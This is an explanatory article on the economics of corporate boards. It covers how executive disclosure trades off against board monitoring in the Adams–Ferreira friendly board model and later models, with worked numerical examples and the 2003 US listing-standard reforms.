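# Board Monitoring and Executive Disclosure: The Friendly Board Trade-off

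## What boards do and why they depend on executives for information

The friendly board trade-off is an idea in the economics of corporate governance, the study of how companies are directed and held to account. A company's board of directors advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs information the chief executive holds to do both. An executive who expects close monitoring has a reason to share less. Economists have therefore argued since the 2000s that shareholders can sometimes gain from a friendly board, meaning one that monitors the chief executive less, or shares more of the chief executive's preferences, than a fully independent board does.

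### Who sits on a board and what it decides

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. An inside director is also an executive of the firm. An outside director has no job there. The rules of the stock exchange that lists the firm's shares define an independent director as an outside director with no other material tie to the firm, such as a large consulting contract.

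Most directors of large American companies are outsiders. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm that analyses the yearly filings of S&P 500 companies, found that the average board had 10.7 directors, 9.2 of them independent. The chief executive was the only non-independent director on 65% of boards and chaired the board at 39% of companies.

Malenko (2023) notes in *Information Flows, Organizational Structure, and Corporate Governance* that the board has the final say over corporate matters but delegates many decisions to the chief executive. Boards usually still decide on the chief executive's hiring, pay and dismissal, and approve large transactions such as acquisitions, share issues and dividends. They rarely reject proposals openly. Malenko cites a study of board minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which 97% of directors' votes were unanimous, although the directors often disagreed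 before voting. In minutes from 39 Chinese listed firms, boards passed more than 99% of the proposals that the firms had to disclose publicly but only 44% of those that stayed private. A record of unanimous public votes is therefore weak evidence that a board is passive.

### Monitoring and advising

Boards monitor executives by evaluating them, withholding approval, overruling their choices or dismissing them. They advise executives by giving them information and judgment while leaving the decision to them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2024) treat these as a board's primary functions in *Survey of boards' monitoring and advisory roles*.

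A board may both advise and monitor the chief executive when it considers an acquisition. Suppose the chief executive of a food company wants to buy a smaller snack maker for $2 billion. One director, who used to run a supermarket chain, warns that retailers will press the merged company for discounts. Another, who has been through several mergers, suggests paying part of the price later, once the snack maker has met its sales targets. This is advice, and the chief executive decides what to change. The directors then vote, and can reject the deal or approve it only at a lower price. If the chief executive has already made several purchases that lost money, they may also start to discuss a replacement. These are forms of monitoring, and the same directors may advise and monitor at the same meeting.

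Boards sometimes stop a deal. In November 2000, Coca-Cola's directors opposed chief executive Douglas Daft's plan to buy Quaker Oats, and the company dropped it. According to Just Food's report *Coca-Cola will not pursue Quaker Oats Transaction*, Daft announced that the company would not go ahead, and the board expressed its "enthusiastic support" for his strategy. Someone who read only that announcement would not have known that the board had overruled Daft. Announcements like this are one reason researchers find monitoring hard to observe from outside.

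Directors tend to describe their job as setting strategy more than supervising management. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) summarises a survey from the early 1990s in which 75% of respondents said that they set strategy, policies or overall direction, 45% mentioned overseeing top management, and 26% mentioned hiring and firing top managers. The survey is old, and only 4.2% of the directors were American. The paper also cites evidence that boards have become tougher over time, including a rising rate of chief executive dismissals from the 1970s onward. Even so, 81% of the roughly 600 US public company directors in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* said that their boards could challenge management on strategy more effectively.

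### Why part-time directors depend on the chief executive

Being an outside director is a part-time job. Spencer Stuart found that the average S&P 500 board met 7.1 times in a year. Its audit committee met 8.1 times and its compensation committee 5.6 times, so a director who served on both would have attended about 21 meetings. Many directors also have other work. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 46% of the independent directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026 were still actively employed, and 37% were current or former chief executives.

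Such people bring general expertise, such as knowing how mergers tend to go wrong and what lenders will accept. They do not know whether the food company's own warehouses have spare capacity, or what its sales staff think of the snack maker's products. Malenko gives this as the reason directors rely on managers for firm-specific information. The gap between what executives and directors know about the firm is called information asymmetry, and executives largely control how much of it remains because they prepare the papers and presentations that the board sees. Directors' other sources are limited. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect much outright wrongdoing by managers directly, and think that at best it depends on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the news media.

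The difficulty is that one fact can serve both of the board's jobs. Suppose the chief executive learns, while preparing the bid, that the snack maker's largest customer may not renew its contract. Directors who hear this can give better advice, such as to make part of the price conditional on the renewal or to wait two months until the customer decides. They can also conclude that the purchase is a mistake and vote it down.

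A chief executive who cared only about shareholders would pass the news on and accept either result. Most executives also care about the private benefits of control, the personal gains from keeping the decision, such as authority, status or reputation. Running a larger company increases all of these. So the chief executive weighs the value of better advice against the risk of losing the deal, which depends on how readily the board intervenes. The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira built their 2007 model of the friendly board around this choice.

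An executive can also slant information without withholding it. Suppose that, with an honest forecast of cost savings, the directors would pay $2 billion for the snack maker, while the chief executive would like to pay $2.2 billion. If the directors took every forecast at face value, the chief executive would submit one that led them to pay $2.2 billion. The directors expect this and discount the forecasts they receive, even honest ones. Economists call such communication cheap talk, meaning that the sender can make any claim without direct penalty, nobody can verify it, and the two sides' interests partly differ. In the standard model, which Malenko sets out, less information gets through as the two sides' preferences diverge, and beyond a certain point none does. A board that shares more of the chief executive's preferences would learn more but would also be more willing to overpay.

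In *Pay Without Performance and the Managerial Power Hypothesis*, a 2005 comment on the debate over executive pay, the MIT economist Bengt Holmström wrote that "getting information requires a trusting relationship with management." He also warned against reforms that ignore the limits on what boards and shareholders can know. Adams (2009) opens *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* with Holmström's sentence and explains that a board has to win executives' trust before they will communicate openly, and that excessive intervention destroys that trust.

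### The American reforms of 2002 and 2003

By then the United States had tightened its rules, after the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud in 2001 and 2002. Many critics blamed inattentive boards. According to Adams and colleagues, Enron's directors paid investors $168 million, including $13 million of their own money.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which dealt mainly with financial reporting and auditing. To carry it out, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, ordered exchanges not to list any company whose audit committee did not meet new requirements. Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq had been reviewing their listing standards at the request of the SEC's chairman. On 4 November 2003 the SEC approved the revised standards, which would require a majority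 of each board to be independent under a stricter definition of independence (SEC, 2003).

The approval order in the Federal Register (2003) gives the details. On the NYSE, a director counts as independent only if the board determines that the person has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a director out automatically, and the bar lasts until three years after the tie ends. They include:

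- employment at the company, or a close relative who is one of its executive officers;
- more than $100,000 a year in direct pay from the company, apart from directors' fees and some other permitted payments;
- a job at another firm whose yearly business with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

Friendship is absent from the list. A chief executive's old college roommate can qualify as independent.

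The order also requires directors who are not managers to meet regularly without management present, and sets rules for the three principal monitoring committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. The compensation committee evaluates the chief executive and sets executive pay. The nominating committee, which often handles governance as well, selects candidates for the board. NYSE companies must fill all three entirely with independent directors. Mondo Visione's *SEC Approves NASDAQ Corporate Governance Rules* records that Nasdaq was more flexible, letting a majority of the independent directors decide on pay and nominations without a separate committee. Nearly all large and mid-sized American companies now have the three committees, according to Tonello's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*.

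These rules give a small group of directors a lot of work. A board with five independent directors and three monitoring committees of three members has nine seats to fill. If it spreads them evenly, four of the five directors sit on two committees each, which leaves them less time for strategy. Researchers have since measured how heavily a board monitors by counting the directors who hold two or more of these seats.

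Companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004 or by 31 October 2004, whichever came first, according to *SEC Finally Blesses NYSE/Nasdaq Governance* (2003). Companies in which one person or group held more than half of the votes did not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees.

The reforms matter to researchers because companies normally choose their own boards, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary firms, one with a large board and weak profits, the other with a small board and strong profits. Comparing the two would make large boards look harmful, even if each firm already had the board size that suited it and the first would do even worse by copying the second. The same problem affects comparisons of strict and friendly boards. The 2003 rules forced some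 companies to change their boards while others already complied, so researchers can compare how the two groups fared before and after, much as they would in an experiment.

The experiment is imperfect because companies that had to change may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Sarbanes-Oxley imposed other new duties at about the same time. The majority requirement probably forced few of the largest companies to do anything, since 78% of S&P 500 directors were already independent in the late 1990s, according to Spencer Stuart. The committee rules had more effect. In 1999 only about a third of audit and compensation committee chairs were independent, and today practically all are.

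### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A strict board blocks more bad proposals than a friendly one, but executives may tell it less about all their proposals. Discussions of this trade-off often treat three different claims as one.

One claim is that executives tell strict boards less. Evidence for this would have to concern what directors know or what executives choose to report. Theory does not settle the question, since Malenko points to recent models in which a friendlier board sometimes learns less.

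Firms do not always lose value when executives withhold information from their boards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive proposes ten acquisitions, eight good and two bad. A friendly board hears everything, and its advice adds $10 million to each good deal, or $80 million in all, but it lets the bad deals through. A strict board hears little and adds nothing to the good deals, but it blocks both bad ones. If each bad deal would lose $60 million, shareholders are $40 million better off with the strict board, despite the executive's secrecy. If each would lose $30 million, the same secrecy leaves them $20 million worse off than they would be with the friendly board.

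The last claim is that shareholders should therefore choose friendlier boards. This follows only if the lost value is real and shareholders have no better way to recover the information. They might instead put another executive on the board as a second source, or give advice and monitoring to two separate bodies, as companies with two-tier boards do. Malenko points out that a company that weakens its board so that the chief executive can act on superior knowledge weakens it for every decision, including those on which the chief executive has a strong bias and little special knowledge. The food company's shareholders may want an indulgent board when it decides which snack maker to buy, but a strict one when it sets the chief executive's pay for the deal.

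## The original friendly board model, step by step

The food company's chief executive had to weigh better advice against the risk of losing control of the decision. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models that choice as a game between shareholders, a unitary board and a chief executive. The 2005 version was a working paper, and the *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2007 with the same formulas.

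As in the snack maker example, the chief executive in the model values control but also wants advice, and the board needs the executive's information to monitor and to advise.

### The decision, the players and the timeline

Suppose the food company has decided to make its own snacks and must choose how much of the production to contract out to other firms. The share it contracts out is y, and the share that would be best for shareholders is ε (epsilon). Nobody knows ε at the start, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Shareholders lose the square of the error, (y − ε)², so contracting out 35% when 40% would be best gives a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025. This loss is in the model's own units, which have no fixed conversion into dollars.

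The chief executive would rather pick ε − g, where g is the bias. For example, an executive who enjoys running a large workforce wants to contract out slightly less than shareholders do, and with g = 0.05 aims for 35% when 40% is best. The executive also gains a fixed amount b, the private benefits of control, from making the decision. Adams and Ferreira include b because some people value power for its own sake, and because an executive whose board has publicly intervened may lose the respect of subordinates and look less attractive to other employers. They quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in 2002 that a formal vote to overrule a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO", and that Douglas Daft of Coca-Cola kept his job after being overruled but had much less power.

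Directors agree with shareholders about the best project but find monitoring costly. Achieving a probability π of taking over the decision costs the board π²/(2I), where I is the board's independence, a number between 0 and 1. A board with I = 0.5 bears twice the cost of a fully independent board for the same amount of monitoring. Less independent boards bear a higher cost because inside directors' careers depend on the chief executive, so they hesitate to act against that person's wishes. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that insiders may be better monitors in one respect, since they know the business. They assume that the career effect is stronger, because otherwise the best monitor would be a board packed with insiders.

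Good decisions need two pieces of information. The first is which set of projects is relevant, which Adams and Ferreira call θ (theta). In the example, the chief executive knows that the company's plants can handle baked snacks but not fried ones. The second is ε, which the chief executive cannot work out alone. Directors with manufacturing experience can work out the right share to contract out, but they have time to study only one kind of snack. They learn ε exactly if they know θ, and nothing useful if they don't.

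The game then runs over four dates:

0. Shareholders hire the chief executive and elect a board with independence I.
1. The chief executive learns θ. With probability 1 − c the directors learn it too. With probability c they do not, and the chief executive decides whether to tell them.
2. The board chooses how hard to monitor and studies the project.
3. With probability π the board takes over and picks y. Otherwise the chief executive picks y after hearing the board's advice.

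The chief executive has to decide about disclosure before the board decides how hard to monitor. Nobody could hold directors to a promise to monitor lightly, because outsiders cannot verify how much effort they put into monitoring. Shareholders can instead commit to light monitoring by electing a board that finds monitoring burdensome. Boards change slowly, so a chief executive can rely on that choice.

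| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Chief executive's bias | 0.05 |
| b | Private benefits of control | 5, with other values for comparison |
| c | Probability that only the chief executive knows θ | 0.5 |
| I | Board independence | Shareholders choose it, from 0 to 1 |
| π | Probability that the board takes over | The board chooses it |
| σ² | Uncertainty about ε that remains after advice | 0.0159 |

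### Why the board's advice comes in intervals

Economists solve such games backwards, from the last date. If the board takes over and knows ε, it picks ε and shareholders lose nothing. If it takes over without knowing ε, it picks the average, one half, and the expected loss is 1/12 (0.0833), the variance of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the chief executive keeps the decision, the board advises. Its advice is cheap talk, and it goes in the opposite direction from the slanted merger forecasts described earlier, so the directors have the motive to exaggerate. Suppose they learn that ε is 0.40. If the chief executive took a report of 0.40 at face value, the company would contract out 35%. The directors would do better to report 0.45, because the chief executive would then subtract the bias and choose 40%. The chief executive can foresee this, so no exact figure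 is credible.

The better-informed party still reveals some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in such a situation this party divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof of the main theorem, gave a counter-example, and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

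The size of the intervals follows from one condition, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states for the general case: a sender whose information falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side. On hearing that ε lies in a certain interval, the chief executive picks the midpoint minus g. Take a boundary with an interval of width w below it and one of width w′ above it. For directors who see ε exactly at the boundary, the lower message leads to a project that is w/2 + g too low, and the upper message to one that is w′/2 − g too high. The two errors are equal when

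w′ = w + 4g.

Each interval is therefore wider than the one below it by four times the bias. In *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) derives the same rule for a manager who wants shareholders to invest too much.

With g = 0.05, each interval must be 0.2 wider than the last. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries fall at 0.133 and 0.467. Four cannot fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. So the directors can credibly tell the chief executive that the right share to contract out is low, middling or high, and the company then contracts out about 2%, 25% or 68%. Directors who know that 40% is best will say "middling". That gets them 25%, which is too low, but because the advice is so coarse, exaggerating to "high" would get them 68%, which is further off.

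The top interval is the widest because the directors always want a larger share than the chief executive does. Their claim that the best share is small is credible because it goes against their interest, but a claim that it is large is less credible because they would want the chief executive to believe it whether or not it were true.

If N is the largest number of intervals that fits, the uncertainty that remains after advice is

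σ² = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is the uncertainty that would remain if the N intervals were equally wide, and the rest is the added uncertainty from the unequal widths that the bias creates. N is −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/g), rounded up. For g = 0.05 this gives 2.70, so N = 3, and σ² = 0.0093 + 0.0067 = 0.0159. Without advice the uncertainty is 0.0833, so advice limited to three possible messages removes about four-fifths of it. The bias itself also hurts shareholders, so when the chief executive decides, their expected loss is σ² + g², or 0.0184 with advice and 0.0858 without.

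Jiang shows that no information passes once the bias reaches 1/4. A footnote in Adams and Ferreira's working paper gives the limit as 1/12, but their formula still gives two intervals for biases between 1/12 and 1/4, so 1/4 is correct.

Wolitzky points out that every cheap talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Adams and Ferreira follow the usual practice of assuming that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium. This is well justified here because Sobel and Crawford showed that, under standard conditions, both sides prefer that equilibrium before the information arrives. But if a board and a chief executive had stopped listening to each other, they would be in the babbling equilibrium, and the chief executive would have no advice to gain from disclosure.

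### Why an informed board monitors harder

At date 2 the directors decide how much effort to put into taking over. Suppose they know θ. If they take over, the loss falls from σ² + g² to zero, because they will know the best project exactly. They choose π to maximise

−(1 − π)(σ² + g²) − π²/(2I).

A little more monitoring saves σ² + g² and costs π/I, so the best choice is π = I(σ² + g²).

Directors who do not know θ have less reason to take over. They would pick one half, while the chief executive would pick one half minus g. Taking over corrects this bias but leaves everyone as ignorant about ε as before, so it saves only g², and the best choice is π = Ig².

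Disclosure therefore raises the probability of a takeover by Iσ². In the example, a fully independent board takes over with probability 0.0184 if it knows θ and 0.0025 if it does not. The informed board is about seven times as likely to take over because it knows the right answer, while the chief executive knows only an interval that contains it.

### When the chief executive tells the board

The chief executive now compares disclosure with silence. After disclosure, the executive keeps control with probability 1 − I(σ² + g²), gains b and loses σ² through imperfect advice. The bias does not lower the executive's payoff here, since the executive wants ε − g. If the board takes over, it picks ε, and the executive loses g² and b. After silence, the executive keeps control more often but chooses without advice, with an expected loss of 1/12. If the uninformed board takes over, the executive loses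 g² and b as well as the expected 1/12.

Subtracting the expected payoff of silence from that of disclosure cancels the terms in g². The chief executive discloses if

(1/12 − σ²) + Iσ² × σ² − Iσ² × b ≥ 0.

Each part has a plain meaning:

- **Better advice**, 1/12 − σ². This is the uncertainty that the board's advice removes when the chief executive decides.
- **Better-informed interference**, Iσ² × σ². An executive who is going to lose the decision would rather lose it to directors who know what they are doing.
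- **Lost control**, Iσ² × b. Disclosure makes a takeover more likely by Iσ², and each takeover costs the executive b.

With a fully independent board and b = 5, disclosure gains the chief executive 0.0674 from better advice and about 0.0003 from better-informed interference, but the expected loss of control is 0.0796. The loss exceeds the gains, so the chief executive does not disclose.

Setting the sum to zero gives the highest degree of independence at which the executive still discloses:

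I′ = (1/12 − σ²) / (σ²(b − σ²)).

The chief executive always shares information with the board if the board's independence is at or below I′, and never does if it is above I′. If the formula for I′ gives a number above 1, or if b is no greater than σ², even a fully independent board hears everything. In the example, this holds for any b up to about 4.25. The threshold is 0.85 at b = 5 and 0.42 at b = 10.

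These values of b are large. The chief executive withholds information only when control is worth more than 50 times 0.0833, the loss from choosing without good advice. The threshold is this high because disclosure to a fully independent board raises the chance of a takeover by only 1.6 percentage points. Adams and Ferreira do not estimate b for real executives, so the example shows how the parts of the model fit together but not how many companies are near the threshold.

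### The board that shareholders would choose

Shareholders choose I knowing how everyone will respond. For a given level of disclosure, more independence always helps them, because the board corrects more mistakes. Only the chief executive's silence stops them from demanding the maximum. Adams and Ferreira prove that this leaves three possible outcomes:

- If I′ is at least 1, shareholders elect a fully independent board and the chief executive discloses.
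- If I′ is below 1 and the information is worth enough, they elect a friendly board with independence exactly I′, and the chief executive discloses.
- If I′ is below 1 and the information is not worth the loss of monitoring, they elect a fully independent board and accept the silence.

In an example with b = 5, only the chief executive knows θ half the time, so c = 0.5. With a friendly board at I′ = 0.85, the directors are always informed and take over with probability 0.85 × 0.0184 = 0.0156. Shareholders lose 0.0184 whenever the board does not take over, so their expected loss is about 0.018.

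With a fully independent board, the chief executive is silent. Half the time the directors learn θ by themselves, and the expected loss is again about 0.018. The other half of the time they learn nothing, and the expected loss is about 0.086. The average is 0.052, nearly three times the loss when the directors know θ.

A rule that forced this company to move from 0.85 to full independence would thus hurt its shareholders, and Adams and Ferreira draw that policy conclusion for countries with unitary boards. The conclusion applies to the 2003 listing standards less directly than it seems to, because independence in the model means willingness to overrule the chief executive. A company that replaced the finance director on its board with the chief executive's old roommate would meet the standards but might leave I unchanged.

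Shareholders want full independence until private benefits, b, exceed 4.25. Beyond that, they must make the board friendlier to keep the chief executive talking, and I′ falls roughly in proportion to 1/b. A board that monitors less corrects fewer mistakes, so shareholders give up more and more to obtain disclosure as b grows. If the directors are likely enough to learn θ by themselves, shareholders eventually do better without the executive's disclosure. They then have no reason to keep the board friendly, so optimal independence jumps back to its maximum.

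Whether independence ever jumps back to 1 depends on c. If only the chief executive is likely to know θ, shareholders are never better off without disclosure, and Adams and Ferreira prove that above some value of c the outcome without disclosure never occurs. In the example, that value is about 0.005. With c = 0.5, independence falls to 0.42 at b = 10 and 0.21 at b = 20, and never recovers. With c = 0.002, it falls to 0.60 at b ≈ 7.1 and then returns to 1.

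This makes the model hard to test. Adams and Ferreira think it would be difficult to measure how much managers tell their boards, so they suggest looking at how independence varies with private benefits. But full independence is best both when the chief executive cares little about control, and the board hears everything, and when the chief executive cares a great deal about it, and the board may hear nothing. A researcher who fitted a straight line through data on such companies could find a positive slope, a negative slope or none. Adams and Ferreira also warn that private benefits may depend on the board, since a chief executive enjoys more power when the board is compliant.

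### Directors who share the chief executive's bias

So far a friendly board has been one that is reluctant to intervene, but directors can also be friendly because they want the same things as the chief executive. For example, a director who built up a large company may honestly believe that firms should do most of their own manufacturing. In an extension of the model, Adams and Ferreira let the board have its own preferences over projects and find that a board whose preferences are closer to the chief executive's gives less distorted advice.

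This follows from the cheap talk formula, in which the quality of the advice depends on the gap between the two sides' preferences, not on how far each side is from the shareholders. Suppose the directors lean the chief executive's way by 0.03, so that the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. The advice can then distinguish five intervals instead of three, and the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.0159 to 0.0065. When the chief executive decides, shareholders lose 0.0090 instead of 0.0184. The board's own choices are now biased too, but this adds only 0.03² = 0.0009 to the shareholders' loss when the board takes over, which rarely happens.

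Shared preferences also make the chief executive more willing to disclose information. An informed board that gives clearer advice has less to correct, so disclosure does less to raise the chance that the board takes control. In the example, the chief executive would keep disclosing to a board with I = 1 until b reached about 11.8, compared with 4.25 before.

If the directors shared the chief executive's whole bias of 0.05, their advice would be perfect and they would never want to intervene. The chief executive would always pick ε − 0.05, and shareholders would lose only 0.0025, compared with 0.018 under the best board in the worked example. On these numbers, shareholders should elect directors who agree with the chief executive about everything. That makes some sense for a single decision in which the bias is small and the chief executive's knowledge is valuable. Malenko describes the same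 trade-off in general terms. An owner can recover lost information by handing over the decision or by choosing a decision-maker whose preferences are closer to the informed party's, but either choice leads to more biased decisions. The argument covers only one decision, however, and the same directors also set the chief executive's pay.

### How much depends on the assumptions

**Directors cannot punish silence.** In the formal model the chief executive always learns θ, so a board that hears nothing knows that the executive is withholding information and could write a contract that cuts the executive's pay for it. Adams and Ferreira explain in a footnote that directors spend little time at the firm and may not know what information to ask for. If there were also a good chance that the chief executive had learned nothing, a penalty for silence would fall on ignorant executives as well as secretive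 ones, and the board would not want to use it. They leave this possibility out of the formulas and assume that such contracts are not worthwhile. That is reasonable for an executive's sense of which product line will work. The assumption is much less reasonable, and the case for a friendly board is weaker, where directors can check afterwards, as with the snack maker's customer contract, where emails and meeting notes may later show what the chief executive knew and when.

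**The chief executive can withhold θ but cannot lie about it.** Only the board's advice is cheap talk in the model. θ is neither good nor bad news, because every set of projects is equally promising before the directors study it, so they have no reason to take silence as a bad sign. By contrast, if an executive keeps quiet about a failing factory, directors who notice the silence may guess the reason. The model covers executives who do not tell the board where to look, which is narrower than hiding losses.

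**Directors cannot improve their chances of learning θ on their own.** In the model, they learn it without the chief executive's help with probability 1 − c, however strict the board is. Real boards can hire consultants or talk to other managers. If such efforts cut c from 0.5 to 0.25, the fully independent board's loss would fall from 0.052 to 0.035, still nearly twice the friendly board's. To match the friendly board's loss, the independent directors would have to learn θ on their own more than 99.9% of the time.

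That figure is so demanding largely because of the scale of the example. Even an informed, fully independent board takes control less than 2% of the time, and under these cost assumptions the probability cannot exceed 15% for any bias small enough for advice to work. Monitoring has so little effect that shareholders lose almost nothing by giving some of it up. If they could have both full independence and disclosure at b = 5, they would gain only 0.00005 over the friendly board.

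A fairer test makes monitoring matter more by cutting the board's monitoring cost to a twentieth, so that an informed, fully independent board takes control 37% of the time. The chief executive then stops disclosing once b, the taste for power, exceeds 0.23, far below the earlier 4.25. At b ≈ 0.26 the threshold is again 0.85. The expected loss is now 0.013 with the friendly board and 0.049 with the fully independent board, while full independence with disclosure would give 0.012. The loss from giving up independence is about 20 times as large as before, yet the friendly board is still clearly better when c is 0.5. Shareholders would now accept silence in some cases where c is below about 0.09, compared with 0.005 before. So the preference for a friendly board does not come only from the weak monitoring in the first example, although the size of its advantage partly does.

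**Advice must be imperfect.** This is the least obvious assumption, and the trade-off disappears without it. If advice were exact, σ² would be zero, and the informed board would monitor with intensity Ig², just like the uninformed one, because only the bias would be left to correct. Disclosure would bring no extra risk, and the chief executive would always choose it. Adams and Ferreira note that the noise need not come from directors deliberately distorting their advice. Honest directors whose messages the chief executive sometimes misreads would have much the same effect. But some of what the directors know must fail to reach the executive, or knowing more would give them no further reason to take the decision away.

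## When a stricter board learns more: later models

In Adams and Ferreira's model, directors depend on the chief executive for information, cannot improve their own chances of finding it, and cannot promise in advance how they will use it. Later economists changed these assumptions, and in some of their models shareholders do better with a stricter board.

### Advising first and overruling later

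Suppose the food company's directors already know what share of its snacks it should contract out, so they can give advice without the chief executive's help. Levit (2019), in *Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, analyses this situation as a game with three steps:

1. The directors advise the chief executive. Their advice is cheap talk.
2. The chief executive chooses a project.
3. The directors see the choice and can move the project towards the one they prefer, at a cost that rises with the size of the change.

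Because changes are costly, the directors correct only part of any error, and the chief executive can exploit this. Suppose everyone knows 40% is best, the chief executive wants 35%, and the directors will undo half of any deviation. The chief executive can then choose 30% and end up with 35% after the correction. The executive therefore acts as if the bias were 0.10 instead of 0.05.

In the full model, only the directors know the best share. Directors who expect this overshooting have more reason to exaggerate, so the chief executive discounts their advice more heavily and fewer distinct messages remain credible. The chief executive also has a reason to ignore advice and follow personal preference, because directors intervene most when the choice is far from the best one and so can be relied on to correct the worst mistakes.

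A reversal may also hurt the executive, through embarrassment or lost pay, and this discourages overshooting. An earlier draft, Levit's *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (2017), gives the formulas. If changing the project by Δ costs the directors δΔ² and the chief executive τΔ², the executive acts as if the bias were

g* = g(1 + δ)/(δ + τ/δ).

This is larger than the true bias g exactly when δ is larger than τ, that is, when a reversal costs the board more than it costs the executive. The table below applies the formula to the contracting-out example with g = 0.05 and δ = 1. At this δ, the directors undo half of any deviation. The board's loss includes its cost of intervening.

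| Situation | Bias the executive acts on | Credible messages | Board's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board cannot reverse | 0.05 | 3 | 0.0184 |
| Reversal costs the executive nothing (τ = 0) | 0.10 | 2 | 0.0204 |
| Reversal costs both sides the same (τ = 1) | 0.05 | 3 | 0.0092 |
| Reversal hurts the executive most (τ = 4) | 0.02 | 5 | 0.0035 |

When the executive faces no penalty for a reversal, the board would be better off without the power to reverse, even though it uses that power only when it gains from doing so. The harm comes entirely from the power's effect on the advice. If the two sides could not communicate, the same power would reduce the board's expected loss from 0.0858 to 0.0467.

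In the 2019 version, Levit concludes that the harm is greatest when the board can intervene easily or the executive is strongly biased, which is when the power to intervene seems most useful. This holds if a reversal barely hurts the executive. If it does hurt the executive, making intervention very easy for the board improves advice, because the executive expects the directors to undo almost the whole deviation and gains little by overshooting.

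The threat also stops working if the chief executive has private information, as chief executives usually do. Directors then cannot tell whether an unusual choice comes from the executive's bias or knowledge. Levit shows that directors no longer intervene harder against a more extreme choice, so the executive acts as if a reversal were painless. In the example, the executive again acts on a bias of 0.10, whatever the value of τ.

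Other economists have reached different conclusions about well-informed executives. Levit points out that in a model by Archishman Chakraborty and Bilge Yilmaz, directors can convey more when the chief executive also has private information, while in one by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, the executive's expertise makes no difference to what directors convey. Levit attributes the disagreement to the board's power to reverse a choice that goes against its advice. An executive's expertise may therefore be a problem for a board that can step in afterwards but not for one that only advises.

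### Directors who can investigate for themselves

In *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016), directors can look for information themselves, at a cost. The chief executive reports to the board, which makes the investment decision. Shareholders can choose directors who want to invest as much as they do, more than they do (a friendly board) or less than they do (an antagonistic board). Directors may be antagonistic if they represent lenders or worry that a conspicuous failure would damage their reputations.

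Suppose, with invented dollar amounts, that the food company must decide how much to invest in a snack plant. The best investment is $100 million if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. The chief executive has market research that is right 70% of the time, so the best investment is $70 million if the research is encouraging and $30 million if it is discouraging. The chief executive always wants to invest $25 million more than shareholders do.

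The directors first investigate demand. If they discover what it will be, they invest accordingly. If they fail, they ask the chief executive what the research showed, and the answer is cheap talk.

Now suppose the research is discouraging, so the chief executive wants to invest $55 million. Unbiased directors who believed the report would invest $30 million after bad news and $70 million after good news. Since $70 million is closer to $55 million, the chief executive reports good news whatever the research shows. The directors know this, ignore the report and invest $50 million.

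Directors who want to invest $5 million more than shareholders do would choose $35 million or $75 million. Both are $20 million away from what the chief executive wants, so the executive has no reason to lie. In general, the executive reports truthfully if the gap between their preferred investment and the board's is at most half the difference between the two possible investments, which is $20 million here.

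The friendly directors hear more from the chief executive but investigate less, because they expect an honest report if their investigation fails. At the investigation cost in Baldenius and colleagues' numerical example, their formulas imply that unbiased directors discover the true demand 54% of the time and friendly directors only 19%. Shareholders still do about 2% better with the friendly board. The advantage disappears once the chief executive's bias exceeds about $30 million, because the directors would then have to favour investing so strongly that their decisions would cost shareholders too much.

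The answer changes if the chief executive knows little. Suppose the research is right only 55% of the time, and the chief executive's bias is $4.5 million. Unbiased directors would choose between $45 million and $55 million, and the executive would report honestly to them. Shareholders still prefer directors who lean against investing by slightly more than $0.5 million, which is just enough to make the report worthless. The directors therefore investigate harder and discover the true demand 54% of the time instead of 52%.

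Here, a stricter board hears less from the chief executive but learns more. Shareholders gain only about 0.03% from the stricter board, compared with 2% from the friendly board in the earlier case. The example shows that an antagonistic board can be best, but the gain gives shareholders little reason to seek one.

Baldenius, Meng and Qiu suggest using a chief executive's tenure as a measure of how much the executive knows. They therefore expect long-serving chief executives to have friendlier boards, and report that existing evidence is consistent with this. But a long-serving chief executive has also had more time to influence the choice of directors, so the same pattern could appear even if shareholders had no say in that choice.

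### Equity pay as another way to get honest reports

Shareholders can also narrow the gap by giving the chief executive shares. In an extension of Levit's model, the chief executive receives a fraction of the firm's value as well as a private benefit that grows with the size of the project, and the bias is inversely proportional to that fraction. Doubling the stake of the snack plant's chief executive would cut the bias from $25 million to $12.5 million. That is below the $20 million limit, so the chief executive would tell the truth even to unbiased directors. Shareholders give up part of the firm's value, but they do not have to accept directors who overinvest.

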